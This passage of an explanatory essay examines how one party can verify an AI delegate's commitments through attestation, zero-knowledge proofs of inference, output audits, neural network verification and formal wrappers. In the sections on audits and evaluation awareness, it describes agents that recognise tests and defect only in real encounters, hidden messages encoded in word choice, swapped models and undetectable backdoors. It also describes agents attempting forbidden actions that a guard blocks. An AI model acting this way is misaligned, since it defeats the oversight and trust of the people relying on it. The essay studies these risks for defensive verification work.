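3. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of a model's arithmetic, signs its own report that it is running in protected mode.
4. Brook checks the signatures and compares the hash with one computed from the software it has inspected.

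The protection now slows computation only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell GPUs, after some tuning, run almost as fast with protection as without it.

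Attestation certifies what the machine loaded at the start. If the weights arrive later, the loaded software has to check their hash. A launch report also can't cover messages the agent reads afterward. Ashby could also run the attested delegate but let another copy make the decisions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) raises a similar worry about agents that promise to forget something, since they could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents them. One way to prevent Ashby's substitution is for the attested program to create a signing key that never leaves the sealed environment. If Ashby's bank accepts only instructions signed with that key, no other copy can make or refuse a grant in the delegate's place.

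With such a link to the action, attested hardware can host something close to a real program game. In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), a seller wants to show an invention to a buyer, who could copy it without paying. Without protection, the seller discloses nothing. The paper proposes that both delegate to programs that run together in secure hardware, which releases only the agreed outputs.

All this assumes that the hardware is sound. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access can extract secrets from current processors by inserting a device between the memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack, so it matters where the delegate runs. If the machine stands in Ashby's own office, then Ashby, whose commitment it is supposed to guarantee, has the best opportunity to tamper with it.

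### Proving which weights produced an output

Ashby can avoid relying on secure hardware by proving mathematically that an output came from the published weights. It can also keep the weights secret, just as a seller can prove statements about a hidden price. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work by layer:

1. Ashby publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model and publishes a hash of the values that pass from each layer to the next.
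3. For each layer, it proves in zero knowledge that the outgoing values follow from the incoming ones and the committed weights.
4. Brook checks every proof, and checks that the commitment belongs to the model Ashby announced.

The proofs for different layers can be computed in parallel. Each proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for layers up to 768 numbers wide, the width of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

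Proofs about larger models take a long time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, although checking the proof takes only 2.4 seconds. That would be tolerable for a yearly grant decision, but an agent that needed 500 such proofs during a negotiation would take 54 hours to produce them. The paper's own protocol commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals only those along a path through the network, which Brook can check in 12 milliseconds. Its proofs are larger, about 3.4 megabytes. Since Brook checks only part of the computation, a single check could miss an error elsewhere.

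A full proof certifies that these weights give this output on this input. It doesn't establish that the input was the right one, so Ashby also has to commit to the system prompt and the stored memory. If the model chooses its words at random, Ashby could run it repeatedly until it refused the grant, and then prove that run. The charities can prevent this by jointly fixing the random seed beforehand. Like a single run, such a proof covers only one input.

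### Why identical weights can give different outputs

Brook could also rerun the delegate on its own computer and compare the results. But outputs can differ between types of GPU, even when the weights, prompt and software are the same and the model always chooses the most probable word. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists the number of GPUs and the number of requests processed together (the batch size) as further causes.

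The reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the decision if "C" and "D" are almost equally probable.

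*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with showing in 2025 that changing batch sizes are the main reason a model's answers vary on the same service. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that outputs were identical to the last bit once the GPU type, software, quantisation, batch size and division of work between GPUs were fixed. The exceptions were some quantised models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and validated it on a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. An auditor therefore needs an accurate record of Ashby's set-up, but not the same hardware.

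Engineers can instead make the arithmetic independent of the batch size. An early method reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, according to Cankaya, while the developers of DeepSeek-V4 claim minimal overhead for theirs. Differences between GPU types are harder to remove. *BlockLock* (2026) claims identical results only within one fixed installation, and treats each GPU type as a separate installation. *Accelerating the Mitigation* demonstrates identical results across three GPU types, but for one kind of layer rather than a whole model.

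If auditors tolerate small differences, a dishonest owner can use them to hide things. Cankaya mentions secret messages encoded in word choice and unreported computations run alongside the declared ones.

### Statistical checks on outputs

An auditor can also compare outputs without requiring an exact match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for an auditor who has a trusted copy of the model and knows the provider's random seed. Fixing the seed determines nearly every word, so frequent mismatches indicate a different model or different settings. The method detected models quantised to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens (words or parts of words), meaning that a random quantised sample looks more suspicious than a random honest one more than 999 times in 1,000. The check adds nothing to the provider's costs.

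Customers who have neither the weights nor the seed can still compare a service's answers with a reference fingerprint of the model it claims to offer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests such an audit on 16 models from 10 families. It covers services that use the wrong model for only some requests, which are harder to catch. If Ashby swapped its delegate in 1 per cent of encounters, an audit of 50 encounters chosen at random would miss every swap about 60 per cent of the time. Ashby could also swap its delegate only for the largest grant, or recognise the auditor's questions and answer them honestly, a tactic that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls benchmark evasion.

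Checks on outputs come after the fact. They can deter Ashby if it has a reputation to lose or a fine to pay, but they do little to deter a charity that plans to cheat once and close down.

### When the agent recognises a test

Even if Brook has an exact copy of the delegate, test runs may mislead Brook when the copy can tell a test from the real decision.

Language models can often tell when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recalls that in 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked, unprompted, that it might be undergoing a test. Researchers later found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could pick out tests of its alignment from transcripts and often understood their purpose. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable current models can often recognise an evaluation. The benchmark uses transcripts from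 real use and from the evaluations that developers now describe when they release a model. It measures how reliably each model tells the two apart and shows testers how easy each evaluation is to recognise.

An agent can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But an agent that did behave differently wouldn't need to be good at recognising tests to pass them and still defect in real encounters. Suppose Ashby's delegate defects only when it is confident that the decision is real. If it is wrongly confident in one test in a thousand, it has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 tests without defecting. If it is also confident in 30 per cent of real encounters, it will defect in those, and Brook will average 1.1 by cooperating instead of the 2 it expected from the tests.

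Making the test more realistic helps, but some differences are hard to remove. For example, a delegate that can request an attestation report from its own hardware may be able to tell whether it is running on the registered machine or on Brook's. Tests can also mislead even when the agent doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug in Claude Code partly because their internal version differed from the one customers used.

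### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Researchers have built tools that prove how a neural network behaves on every input in a given set, and they compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that thirteen tools took part this year. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one.

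The best verifiers bound each layer's possible outputs and carry the bounds forward to the next. Suppose a network computes max(0, *x*) − *x* for some *x* between 0 and 1. The result is always 0. A crude verifier that bounds the two terms separately can show only that the result is between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of *x* at one half and bounding each part separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. Further splits narrow the bounds more but take more computation. The leading verifiers start with tighter bounds and split when necessary.

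The competition's tasks differ widely in size:

| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 300 neurons | Advice stays within set limits over ranges of five inputs |
| Sentence classifier | One hidden layer of 128 units | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Same class if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
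| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million weights | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Networks can be hard to verify for reasons other than size. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks whose developers trained them specifically to be easy to verify. One of them classifies 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly, but the verifier can certify only 66 per cent of its answers against changes of up to 2/255. Across all six networks, the winning tool failed to settle 5 per cent of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each.

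These results also aren't quite proofs that others can check. The competition requires a tool that reports a violation to produce the input that causes it, but doesn't yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Many tools also analyze the network as if its arithmetic were exact, although the computer that runs it rounds.

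If Ashby's delegate were a network of 300 neurons with five numerical inputs, Brook might well get the assurance it wants. A commitment such as "cooperates with every program that cooperates" is much harder to state, because it concerns programs that share a behaviour, and these don't form a neat region around one example. The sentence classifier has a mild version of this problem. Its box contains the paraphrases the researchers generated, but another paraphrase may fall outside it.

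### What researchers have tried for language models

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, with 124 million weights, keeps the same next word when its internal representation of a text changes slightly. It uses 50 samples for each size of change, and one part of its bound is an empirical estimate, doubled for safety. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes up to a model with 1.2 billion weights, but examines it one block of layers at a time, within a separate region for each sentence. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces part of GPT-2 with a simple symbolic program and verifies the result on 1,280 prompts, but states that this doesn't verify the original GPT-2. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes translating language models into simpler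 machines that mathematicians already know how to analyse.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, handle much larger models, with up to 70 billion weights, by checking one prompt at a time. Their tool bounds the probability that the model's reply has some property. Suppose the prompt is Brook's program and the delegate answers "C" with probability 0.90 and "D" with probability 0.04. The remaining 0.06 belongs to longer replies that the tool hasn't followed yet, so the probability of cooperation is between 0.90 and 0.96. The tool then follows the most probable unfinished reply. If that reply has probability 0.04 and splits into 0.03 for cooperation and 0.01 for defection, the bounds become 0.93 and 0.95.

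Longer replies leave more cases undecided. Wadhwa and colleagues allowed up to 32 tokens when they tested whether models complete computer code securely, and each prompt took about two minutes. They called a prompt risky if the model had less than a 90 per cent chance of completing it securely. For the largest model, 155 of 300 prompts were provably risky, 25 were provably safe and 120 were undecided. Each bound holds for one prompt and one sampling setting, and the tool needs the model's probabilities for every next token. These bounds give Brook a rigorous form of mixed-strategy simulation, which is enough for a single known encounter with a delegate that answers in one word.

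Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes their output longer. Brook cannot always learn the answer from that reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues examined two such models on the coding task and found that the reasoning often contained a secure draft. In those cases, the final answer was still provably risky 22 per cent of the time for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

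Better tools won't remove every obstacle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that someone who trains a model by certain methods can hide behaviour in it that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the weights. So when Ashby has trained the delegate, giving Brook the weights may not be enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

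### A small program around the model

Defenders of proof can reply that Brook doesn't need to prove anything about the model. Ashby can put the commitment in a small program that sits between the model and the outside world. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because Ashby can write that program so that it is easy to prove things about.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops this idea for an agent that uses tools. The parties write their agreement in a formal language. The agent then runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock, whose identity both parties confirm by attestation. To use a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps to the agreement in every case that the tool's formal description allows. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

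In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. It tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport elsewhere because of a fraudulent email. The Airlock blocks both actions because no valid proof exists for either. It does this without detecting the conflict of interest or the fraud, and the guarantee holds for every agent, however clever or malicious.

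Simpler guards already work in tests. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's actions against a policy written in Lean. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents took at least 33 forbidden actions and guarded ones took none. That result is nearly guaranteed, since the guard blocks whatever the policy forbids. More usefully, when the guard told agents which rule they had broken, they completed about as many tasks as they did without it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further and verifies the program that runs the agent, so that every agent written for it has the same security guarantees.

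### What such a wrapper can promise

A wrapper can easily guarantee that an agent will *not* do something. Ashby's wrapper could block payments to any charity that hasn't paid Ashby. But an agent that never requests a payment also satisfies this rule, so Brook can't rely on the rule to get a grant.

The wrapper can promise an action only if it controls whatever the action requires. The Airlock holds the travel agency's fee of 300 euros from the start. It pays the fee once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, without asking the family again, and it refunds the money if the visa is refused or 30 days pass. The charities could use the same device without proving anything about a language model. Each would deposit its grant, and the wrapper would pay out both grants if it held both, or return a single deposit at the deadline. Each charity would get 2 if both deposit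 and 0 otherwise.

The promise covers only what the wrapper controls and what the agreement describes. The travel agent can still choose a hotel rated 7 that pays a commission over one rated 9 that doesn't. A formal proof also can't establish whether a hotel deserves its 7, so the parties choose another model in advance to judge this and treat its answer as true. If the description of a tool is wrong, for instance because it omits a fee that a booking site adds, the agent can exceed the budget even though the proof is correct.

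Writing the rules can also introduce errors. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to translate written policies into rules, then checks the rules for defects. Without one of these checks, attackers got a harmful action past the rules in between 2 and 14 per cent of attempts, depending on the set of tasks. The method adds little burden for payments and bookings, where the user names the recipient, but too much to be practical for open-ended messaging, where the agent must work out whom to write to from what it reads. A negotiating agent spends most of its time on such messages. A wrapper can stop it from accepting less than an agreed price, but "negotiate in good faith" is much harder to turn into a rule that a program can check.

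Brook also has to know that the wrapper it inspected is the one that controls the money. This still requires attestation, or a third party that both charities trust to run the wrapper. But it is much easier to establish for a wrapper than for a model, because the wrapper's text is short, its decisions don't depend on how a GPU rounds, and Ashby can update the model inside it without asking Brook to inspect anything again.
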